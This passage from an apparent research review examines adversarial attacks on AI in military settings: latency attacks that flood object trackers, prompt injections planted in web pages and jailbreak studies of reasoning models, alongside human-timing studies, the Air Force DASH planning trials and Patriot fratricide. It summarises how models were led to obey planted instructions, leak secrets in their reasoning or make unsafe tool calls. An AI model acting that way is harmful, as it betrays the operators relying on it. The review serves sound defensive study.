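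Ma and colleagues then tested whether such delays cause crashes, using Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the test car approached a junction with a stop sign. They ran each scenario ten times with each tracker. The car crashed in 95% of runs under SlowTrack and in none without an attack. The 95% figure is calculated from the paper's table of runs, although its introduction gives 70%. Two earlier attacks, which targeted only the detector, caused crashes in 20% and 41% of runs. The researchers fed the measured delay into the driving software but not the altered video, so the crashes show the effect of delay alone, even if the car's perception is otherwise perfect.

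The attacker in these tests knew the detector's design and parameters and altered the video digitally. Ma and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack would work well in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) partly addressed this question by projecting patterns into a driving scene and filming it. The average latency was 2.5 seconds, which was less than in the digital tests but still far too long for a moving car.

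Other results are much less alarming. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published attacks on the overlap filter, and the abstract of *Latency NMS Attacks* reports "very limited negative effects" in realistic settings. According to the survey, they used 15 versions of the YOLO family of detectors and seven types of hardware. An attack built for one version or size of detector did not work on another, and patterns meant to work on any image failed when the set of images changed. The researchers also calculated that the filter could not exceed a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor, because the detector limits how many candidates it passes on. On an ordinary processor, one older detector could still take 2 seconds. They did not test SlowTrack, which gets most of its effect from the tracker, so their results do not refute Ma and colleagues' findings. The results do suggest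 that a slowdown measured in one set-up may be a poor guide to the slowdown in another.

This differs from the altered photographs, which fooled a model they were not designed to target. The comparison is rough because the photographs' makers had optimised them to work on unfamiliar models, and labelling a photograph is a different task from tracking. Still, an attacker who lacks the exact target system may find it easier to cause a wrong answer than a late one.

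### Newer detectors and the size of the disturbance

Some newer detectors have no overlap filter and take the same time however many objects they report. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the pipeline. They ran three such detectors with four kinds of tracker on an embedded computer of the kind used in robots, using 593 frames of real driving video and a deadline of 33 milliseconds. Under attack, the detectors' latency stayed within 1% of normal, but the trackers slowed down because they received more objects.

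The slowdown depended on how strongly the researchers disturbed the image. Colour values could change by up to 8 steps out of 255 at the standard small setting, and by up to 32 in a separate stress test. The table gives the slowdown of the whole pipeline and the share of frames that finished late.

| Detector and tracker | Small disturbance | Frames late | Stress test | Frames late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
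| YOLOv10-n with ByteTrack | 1.47 times | 0% | 6.90 times | 62% |
| YOLOv10-n with OC-SORT | 2.11 times | 0% | 13.54 times | 100% |
| YOLOv10-n with BoT-SORT and motion compensation | 1.14 times | 12% | 3.30 times | 100% |
| RT-DETR-l with ByteTrack | 1.09 times | 0% | 1.90 times | 26% |
| RT-DETR-l with OC-SORT | 1.11 times | 0% | 2.19 times | 78% |

ByteTrack and OC-SORT spend most of their time matching detections to tracks, and they missed no deadlines at the small setting. BoT-SORT missed some, mainly because it also corrects for the camera's movement, which uses up most of the spare time. 7% of BoT-SORT's frames were late even at a weaker setting, where the attack slowed the pipeline by only 1%.

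The results in the table fit the deadline condition well. With YOLOv10-n and OC-SORT at the small setting, tracking time rose from 3.8 to 11.1 milliseconds, a slowdown of 2.9 times. Judging by these figures, the whole pipeline normally takes about 6.6 milliseconds, so tracking would have had to slow down about eightfold to make a typical frame late. Spare time also explains why a slowdown of 2.11 times made no frames late with YOLOv10-n, while one of 2.19 times made 78% of frames late with RT-DETR-l, a larger detector whose normal latency is already close to 20 milliseconds.

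The attacker in TrackFlood also knows the deployed model and can alter pixels between the camera and the detector. An attacker with that much access to a weapon could probably cause more serious harm than a delay.

### Work caps and what they discard

The most direct defence is a work cap, a limit on the number of items that may enter a computationally demanding stage. The cap applies whether or not the input looks like an attack, so an attacker cannot evade it by disguising the input. Its effect depends heavily on where designers place it. Gu and colleagues point out that a common setting in detection software limits how many boxes leave the overlap filter. This setting cannot make the filter faster, because it applies after the filter has run. It limits the new objects reaching the tracker in each frame, but old false tracks can still accumulate in memory.

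*TrackShield* (2026) puts the caps inside the tracker, just before it compares tracks with detections. It sets them from normal video so that ordinary scenes rarely reach them. In one test, the tracker made three rounds of comparisons per frame, with at most 24 × 20, 4 × 19 and 2 × 4 pairs, or 564 in total. Without caps, SlowTrack had raised the average number of remembered tracks on the same type of computer from about 20 to nearly 1,700. Comparing that many tracks with up to 500 detections could involve more than 800,000 pairs.

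According to the survey, the caps alone cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds, and deleting tracks that looked false cut it further to 6.3. The share of frames missing a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. However, the system with TrackShield was still unreliable. SlowTrack had reduced the tracking score from 57 to 1 on a standard scale where 100 is perfect, and the defence did not make the tracker accurate again. The defence also reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. On normal video, a cautious setting lowered the score by about one point, while the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57 to 15.

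A cap can leave other stages unprotected. TrackShield's designers tried a tracker that also compares the appearance of objects. This comparison ran before the caps applied and accounted for almost all of the 10.9 seconds that tracking took under attack.

TrackFlood tested a simpler cap, placed between the detector and the tracker, that admits only the highest-confidence detections. The results below are for RT-DETR-l and ByteTrack under the small disturbance.

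| Detections admitted per frame | Share of normal detections kept | Pipeline slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100% | 1.08 times |
| 40 | 97% | 1.07 times |
| 20 | 70% | 1.06 times |
| 10 | 42% | 1.01 times |

The tightest cap discarded 58% of the detections in normal video to prevent an 8% slowdown that had not made any frame late. It was not worth using against this attack, though a cap might be against a stronger one. Capping worked better with YOLO26-n, which reports fewer objects. A cap of 10 kept 95% of detections and reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.10 times. Gu and colleagues counted detections without checking them against the real scene, so some of the discarded ones may have been false alarms.

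They also warn that an attacker who knows about the cap could give false objects higher confidence than real ones. The tracker would then finish on time but ignore the real objects. The cap would turn a latency attack into an integrity attack, which could lead to a missed engagement in an air defence system.

A cap on tracked objects is easiest to justify where the number of real objects has a natural limit, as it roughly does in a street scene. In air defence, opponents choose how many objects to send, and they use swarms of drones and decoys to try to exceed what the defence can handle. If designers set a cap of 20 tracks based on ordinary air traffic and an enemy sends 30 real drones, the system drops ten of them even if nobody has tampered with its software. A military cap would at least need a rule for what to drop first, such as the objects that are furthest away or moving away from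 the ship.

### Does more computing time buy robustness?

In the experiments described so far, the attacker caused the extra computation. A defender might also choose to spend more time on each input to try to reduce mistakes. Researchers can test whether this works by varying how long reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, spend on each input.

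Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker used to try to make it answer "42" or some other wrong number. In another set, the model answered questions with the help of a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions. On the mathematics tasks, the attacker's success rate at any fixed level of effort generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. On the web-page tasks, it reached zero in most settings. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

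They also asked 40 people to break o1-preview's content rules without telling them how long the model was reasoning. At the lowest of five reasoning levels, people needed 11 attempts on average for each success, and at the highest they needed 22.6. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. More reasoning made the model harder to break here, but people still succeeded at every level.

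The gains largely disappeared when the rule was unclear. Zaremba and colleagues had an attacking model rephrase harmful requests so that they looked harmless, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. They attributed this more to disagreement about what counts as a violation than to a failure of robustness. This is still a problem for military use, because military rules can be less clear than "ignore text from this source". Whether an approaching aircraft shows hostile intent is a matter of judgement, and longer reasoning may not settle it.

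Images were another weakness. OpenAI's vision model was wrong 46% of the time on the altered photographs described earlier, and still wrong 39% of the time with the most reasoning reported.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 smaller open models. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). When they looked only at final answers, they largely confirmed the earlier result. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Its success rate at keeping a password secret rose from about 60% to 80%. For harmful requests, more reasoning made little difference.

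The picture changed when they counted what appeared in the reasoning itself. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction's effects fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability. If each token has at least a chance p of containing something harmful, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

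1 − (1 − p)^L.

With an illustrative p of one in 10,000, the chance is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. This increase matters most for secrets, because an attacker who can read the reasoning needs to see the password only once. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it matters less when the attacker wants to change the final answer.

Longer reasoning can make a model less safe if the model can act while it is still reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models call outside software partway through. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. A planning assistant that could redirect a drone or send an order before finishing its analysis would have the same problem. Delaying all actions until after the final answer would avoid it, but would make the assistant somewhat slower to act.

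McDonald and colleagues then proposed that the results were mixed because extra computing helps most when a model's training has prepared it for the kind of data the attacker produces. They compared three related models with different amounts of training on altered images. Each model labelled the altered photographs twice, once with a short answer and once after reasoning step by step.

| Model | Training on altered images | Correct, short answer | Correct, with reasoning | Gain |
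|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38% | 44.5% | 6.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56% | 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62% | 73% | 11 points |

McDonald and colleagues stress that only the gains in the last two rows are statistically significant by their standard. The smallest and largest gains differ by only nine of the 200 photographs, so this test alone is fairly weak evidence. In a second, more convincing test, an attacker with full access to the model adjusted an image step by step until the model named the wrong shape, colour or texture. When the researchers added an instruction that counteracted the attack and repeated it five times, the average number of steps needed rose from 25 to 63 against Delta2, but only from 6 to 7 against the untrained model.

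The hypothesis agrees with the theory of sequential tests, in which further looks help little if each one carries almost no information about the truth. It also suggests a trade-off between robustness and reliability. On unaltered photographs with short answers, the untrained LLaVA model got 69.5% right and Delta2 got 62%.

Even where longer reasoning helps, there may not be time for it. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, 16,000 tokens take 160 seconds. A headquarters checking a list of buildings can wait that long, but a ship with a 10-second window has time for 1,000 tokens at most. If the length of reasoning can vary, an attacker can also try to change it. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports an innocent-looking prompt that had the opposite effect, setting off tens of thousands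 of tokens of reasoning. A fixed limit on reasoning guarantees an answer on time, but it may cut off the analysis of a hard case that nobody has tampered with.

### From cars and chatbots to weapons

There is much less public evidence about weapons themselves. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers usually test such attacks in simulations or under more controlled conditions than on a battlefield. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who manages a DARPA programme on the subject, said in DARPA's account of the programme that there is no well-developed way to check whether AI systems already in service are vulnerable to these attacks.

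The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their faults. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* describes the programme's targets as autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within a few years. The test platforms are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. DARPA also plans to give the team different amounts of information about the target system to find out how much that knowledge matters.

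Those two choices address the largest gaps between the driving experiments and a real weapon. SlowTrack and TrackFlood altered the input to a single camera. An attacker has more to falsify if a weapon compares the camera image with radar or a thermal image, and a pattern that deceives a colour camera may not show up in infrared. But each extra sensor also adds detections to match, and an attacker could inflate that work. Armed forces keep their models secret, which should help because the attacks on the overlap filter transferred poorly between detectors. That protection ends if an enemy recovers a crashed drone with its software intact.

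The mechanism probably carries over to military systems better than the numbers do. When a radar tracker compares every return with every stored track, its workload grows in the same way as a camera tracker's. An opponent can exploit this without altering pixels, since jammers that replay radar pulses and cheap decoys already create false targets. But designers of military radar have expected false targets for decades, and many of their systems do not use neural networks for tracking. A navy can learn almost nothing about its own latency under jamming from a figure such as 28 times, which was measured on street video. The deadline condition is more useful, because engineers can use their own system's normal latency, deadline and stage times to calculate how much slowdown it can tolerate.

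The harm a delay does also depends on the weapon. Suppose an attack adds one second, about as much as SlowTrack did to the most realistic pipeline. A ship with a 10-second decision window would lose a tenth of it, while an active protection system on an armoured vehicle would fail completely against a grenade fired at close range. A second makes no difference to a drone watching a building, where a wrong label is the greater danger.

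The language-model experiments are closest to the work of staffs that use AI to summarise reports or propose targets. An enemy can plant false text in intercepted messages or public posts, as Zaremba and colleagues planted instructions in web pages. Their tests measured whether a model obeyed an instruction it should have ignored, but an enemy would not have to give any instructions. A plausible false report that a command post has moved into a school breaks none of the model's rules, and a model that reasons about it for longer may just produce a better argument for striking the school.

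## Experiments with human operators and planning staffs

Someone reviewing a machine's recommendation needs to understand the situation to catch the machine's mistakes. Psychologists call this understanding situational awareness and divide it into perceiving what is present, grasping what it means and predicting what will happen next. Much of the evidence on how quickly people acquire it comes from research on self-driving cars, because carmakers need to know how much warning drivers need before taking back control.

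In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik uses three figures from research of this kind to argue for a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. According to Viteznik, drivers gain hardly any awareness in less than about 3 seconds and keep gaining it until about 7, and people identify targets worse when position updates arrive about 10 seconds late. The first two figures are less precise than they look, and the third is a delay in the updates rather than time to think.

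### What people notice in 1 to 20 seconds

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) is probably the source of the 7-second figure. In the study, 34 drivers aged 20 to 31 each watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, the drivers placed cars on a plan of the road to show where the others had been at the end, and marked each one as faster than their own car, slower or equally fast.

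The table shows how much the answers improved between clip lengths. Each figure is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants judged | 1 to 3 s | 3 to 7 s | 7 to 12 s | 12 to 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Positions | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
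| Relative speeds | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the car count levels off at about 7 seconds, because participants did not do significantly better after 20 seconds than after 7. But the count hardly improved between 3 and 7 seconds and improved moderately between 7 and 12. Speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested.

The steps may be uneven because clips of different lengths showed different traffic, and some scenes were much harder than others. The overall benefit of longer viewing is more certain. Two groups watched clips of the same 24 scenes that ended at the same moment but started at different ones, and the longer clip produced better speed judgements in 23 scenes.

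Less evidence supports the 3-second figure. In this study, people put cars in the correct lane about as well after 3 seconds as after 20, but they were far from understanding the whole scene. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises another possible source of the figure, an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning and most safely with 7. That experiment measured how people drove, so it does not show that awareness begins at 3 seconds.

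Lu and colleagues review other simulator studies that suggest different thresholds. In one, few drivers with 2 seconds' warning got through a hazardous situation safely, while drivers with 5 or 8 seconds did much better. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

People can act long before they understand a situation. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) note in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* that drivers in urgent situations take the wheel or press the brake after as little as 1 second on average. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* treats this takeover time as the minimum that any warning must allow. Likewise, a supervisor who presses an abort button within a second has reacted quickly but has not necessarily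 judged the target.

Eriksson and Stanton, whose work EE World describes, found that drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A designer who allows only the average time therefore gives many drivers too little time to take over.

Designers cannot rely on asking people whether they had enough time. In the 2017 experiment, participants who felt that they had enough time did not perform significantly better than the rest. This result also casts doubt on the figure of about 12 seconds that *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* cites as the time people take to feel safe enough to resume driving. That figure comes from a pilot for the 2017 study, in which seven people pressed the space bar when they felt ready.

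In the later experiment by Lu and colleagues, some clips showed a stationary car blocking the lane ahead, and the 32 participants had to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing. They then rebuilt the scene as before. The danger made little difference to their awareness, except in 1-second clips, where it apparently kept them from checking the mirror. Awareness of the whole scene was only weakly to moderately correlated with choosing the right action. This makes sense, since a driver about to hit a stationary car mainly needs to know which neighbouring lane is free. An officer who has to decide about one radar track may also need only one or two specific facts.

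A military time limit is hard to derive from these results. An air defence officer is normally watching the screen already, while a driver may have been reading, so the officer might need less time. A radar console also displays speed as a number, so the officer doesn't have to estimate it, which was the slowest judgement in the table. But the cars in the clips kept to their lanes, most of them at constant speed, and nobody was trying to deceive the viewer. Lu and colleagues think their 2017 results may underestimate the time that real drivers need. They also reject any general recommendation because the time depends so strongly on how complex the traffic is, and the same objection applies to a universal five-second rule.

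### Positions that are 10 seconds old

The third figure comes from research on friendly fire. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had volunteers guard a checkpoint in a modified video game. Each of the two experiments had 24 volunteers, who were staff of Canada's defence research agency, students working there and people from local universities. Characters came into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies. They could tell friend from enemy by the character's uniform, its weapon, how it walked and whether it was aiming its rifle.

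In the first experiment, participants worked with no aid, with a handheld map showing friendly soldiers as blue dots, or with a rifle-mounted device that lit up when they pointed it at a friendly soldier and pressed a key. Both aids helped them shoot more enemies and fewer friendly soldiers.

The second experiment tested what happens when the map is late. Everyone completed four rounds in the same order:

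1. The map showed current positions.
2. The map was 10 seconds late, and the participants did not know.
3. The map was 10 seconds late, and the experimenters told them so.
4. The map showed current positions again.

The participants shot more than 90% of the enemies in every round, with no significant difference due to the delay. But they shot friendly soldiers far more often when the map was late. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 10 seconds, so a participant might see a figure where the map showed no friend and conclude that it was an enemy. Warning participants about the delay did not help. They knew that the positions on the map were old, but still did not know where the soldiers were now.

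The 10 seconds are therefore the age of the data. Nobody in the experiment had to wait, although Viteznik treats 10 seconds as the longest a person can wait before waiting has "real costs". Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times, because they could not tell when a participant had first noticed a figure. They call the choice of 10 seconds "somewhat arbitrary" and tested no other delay, so the harm might begin at 2 seconds or at 8. They picked 10 because earlier military exercises had used it as a target for timely updates. Tracking systems at the time typically lagged by several minutes.

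The result supports shorter latency, because a faster data link would reduce false engagements without taking any time away from the soldier. A faster link would not be enough if the information were unreliable. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, another infantry experiment, the reliability of a rifle-mounted identification aid affected how many friendly targets people engaged, but had no significant effect on how many threats they missed. In this case, using the aid improved safety without noticeably lengthening reaction times.

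### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice available from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

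The participants were members of the public, so the result is only indirect evidence about trained crews. It does suggest that a short introduction to AI could make an operator more prone to automation bias than no introduction. Military personnel can also trust AI too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an earlier DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

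Viteznik and Schwarz both expect people to defer more when they have less time. This is plausible because a person who cannot check anything has only the recommendation to go on. Deferring can be the right choice. If software is right 97% of the time and an officer with five seconds to look is right 80% of the time, the officer will usually do better to accept the software's advice. The damage comes from cases where the officer had the information to spot the software's error but did not use it.

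A direct test would give the same officers a series of recommendations, some of them wrong, with 5 seconds for each in one session and 15 in another. The experimenters would count the wrong ones the officers approved. The case for waiting depends heavily on that count, because it shows what share of false targets a human review catches. The driving and infantry experiments do not measure that share.

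### The Air Force's planning trials

The most prominent recent experiments with military staff concern planning, where people usually have minutes or hours. These are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), part of the Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect the command networks of the Air and Space Forces. In each two-week trial, software teams build AI tools for one part of the planning process, and the Air Force compares the results with those of staff working without AI.

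| Trial | Staff without AI | With AI | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Not given | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than staff |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds | "On par" with staff, but not all viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for staff |
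| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time | No figure |

A course of action is a worked-out plan that a staff proposes to a commander. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first trial, which brought Air Force personnel and software developers together in Las Vegas. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the trial's main result, a sevenfold gain in speed with no loss of accuracy.

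### DASH-2 and the subtle errors

In DASH-2, six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a given target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools' accuracy was "on par with human performance" after only two weeks of development. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who works on the programme, told reporters that although the tools had produced more courses of action, these "weren't necessarily completely viable".

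As an example, General Claude told The War Zone that a tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. Nobody would notice this by glancing at the plan, because the weapon and the target are each sensible on their own. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because staff make mistakes too. According to the official release, one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. If the staff had also been right 70% of the time, about one of their three plans would have been bad, compared with three of the software's ten. The accuracy would have been the same, but a reviewer would have had about three times as many bad plans to find.

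The Department of War reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need at least 50 hours to check one tool's output. In practice, the software would have to rank the solutions and show people only a few. The ranking would determine which options a commander sees, so its quality would matter at least as much as the tool's speed.

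Checking also reduces the gain in speed. Breaking Defense calculates that the tools produced plans 400 times as fast as the staff. If an officer took one minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole process would take about 10 minutes instead of 16. That would still be useful and yield more options, but the gain would be far smaller than 400-fold. If each check took more than about 95 seconds, reviewing ten machine plans would take longer than writing three by hand.

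General Claude concluded that a person would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future". He blamed the errors largely on the two-week schedule, which left no time for "all the checks and balances", and said that the Air Force would spend longer on a system it meant to use. He may well be right that more development would have removed the infrared error. The trial still shows how haste in building a tool can combine with speed in using it, because the developers had no time to include the weather and the tool produced output faster than anyone could examine it.

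### DASH-3 and the 97% figure

DASH-3 produced the most favourable result. US, Canadian and British personnel had to devise complete plans for problems such as an airstrike, the rerouting of aircraft from a damaged base and the protection of a drifting warship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human ones. The tools took less than a minute, while people took around 19. (The same article also gives the gain as "up to 90%", which would be closer to two minutes.)

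In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme team, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but had only an hour to solve problems that also involved land, sea, space and cyberspace. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data.

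The people and the tools received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages that included tables of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of this material, unlike the best tools. But the company behind the best tool had prepared the material by hand, standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form its software could use. If the 19 minutes is how long people took working from the raw briefing, the tool's time of under a minute leaves out a good deal of human work.

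The comparison still has value despite these limits. Staff in a real war would also be tired, hurried and faced with problems they had never trained for, and it is worrying that half of the plans in the experiment would not have worked. A tool that stores every missile's range could help most in those conditions. The comparison is much weaker evidence of how an experienced team would perform on a familiar problem with its own equipment.

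The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and a top score tends to be partly luck. If seven tools each had an 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and the Air Force graded 30 plans from each, the top tool would score about 93% on average by chance alone. The reported gap between the best tool and the staff is too wide for luck to explain unless very few plans were graded, but the same tool might well score below 97% in another test. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best staff team, or the average tool against the average team. Henley's article gives neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans.

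The simulation could not fully model weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Such an announcement amounts to an instruction to use another airfield. It does not test whether a tool would fail to work out for itself that cloud will blind an infrared sensor, which was the type of error General Claude described from DASH-2. The 97% therefore does not show that the developers had fixed that type of error.

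Henley's article also does not explain who graded the plans, what criteria they used to judge viability, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The wording suggests that the graders asked whether a plan would work. A plan can work and still hit the wrong building, so a viability score does not measure the risk to civilians.

Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. The tools worked from a small set of documents that people had checked, which makes such errors less likely. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions an opponent who planted false reports or tampered with the data. DASH-3 is therefore evidence that the tools are reliable in prepared conditions, but it did not test their robustness to such interference, and the experiments on machine perception give good reason not to assume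 it.

The published results also do not show whether reviewers caught the remaining errors. If 97% of plans were viable, an officer would see a flawed one about once in every 33, and might have stopped checking closely by then. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools, although she described some of their output as "about 80% solutions". The Air Force presents this growing trust as a success, which it would be if the officers' trust matched the tools' accuracy. Checking that requires counting the flawed plans they accepted and the sound ones they rejected.

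### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools in a larger trial called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Capt. Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task "a week ago" and could now finish five or six.

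Part of that gain may come from practice. Sochia compared one week with the next, and by the second week his team knew the kind of problem and the people around them. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half of the teams start with the tools and half without. A fivefold or sixfold gain is probably too large to come from a week's practice alone, but the figure is one officer's estimate. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that the quality of the plans also rose in the second week, but neither she nor Ohlund gave a viability figure.

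Accuracy matters more when tools depend on each other, because a mistake at one stage passes to the next. If each of three stages is right 97% of the time and nobody corrects errors in between, the whole chain is right about 91% of the time. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force's framework has 13 steps, and generating courses of action is only one of them. At 97% accuracy per step, a 13-step chain would be right only about 67% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and later tools or people may catch some of them, but they show why the accuracy of one step can't be taken as the accuracy of a whole plan.

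A further DASH took place in July 2026. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes its task as recommending actions against targets and rapidly generating courses of action. The scenario included rules of engagement that changed while the teams worked. The article gives no results for speed or accuracy. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but they will make the quality of plans harder to score, since two competent officers may disagree about which plan is best.

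### When faster was also better

Speed and quality both improved in DASH-3, where the work was largely remembering and combining facts from a prepared briefing, which computers do better than overloaded people. Quality also improved in Bryant and Smith's experiment when the map was up to date, because the soldier got better information without losing time by looking at it. In both cases, the machine took over a task that had used up people's attention or left them with old data.

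In DASH-1, speed rose and accuracy stayed about the same. DASH-2 had the same result according to the official account, but with more plans there were also more bad ones to find. The driving experiments instead reduced the time people had to watch, and those who watched for less time made worse judgements, especially about other cars' speed relative to their own.

The planning results also depend on how commanders use the time saved. If Sochia's team still completed one task an hour, its members could spend most of that hour checking for problems, such as cloud that would blind an infrared sensor. If they completed six, they would have ten minutes for each, including the time to run the software. Ohlund welcomed the output of DASH-2 because it would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", which suggests that the Air Force would rather use the time to complete more tasks.

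## Accident investigations in automated air defence

Air defence crews have had to decide whether to fire while believing that a missile was about to hit them, which none of the volunteers or staff officers in these experiments believed. After some crews shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators reconstructed what they saw and how long they had to decide. The systems in these cases followed rules programmed by engineers and did not learn from data. The investigations therefore provide a good deal of evidence about crews and automation, but they do not show how often a machine-learning classifier would make the same mistakes.

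### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States deployed up to 40 batteries and four allies added 22. These batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone in the coalition or did any damage.

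Patriots also shot down two friendly jets. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), one interceptor killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado in late March, and two of a newer type killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in early April. These were two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, to explain how its crews had come to shoot down friendly jets.

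Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among ordinary air traffic, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It allowed the mode in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and quick for a person to control each step.

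A rough calculation gives an idea of the time available. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path to a range R flies for about

√(2R ÷ g) seconds,

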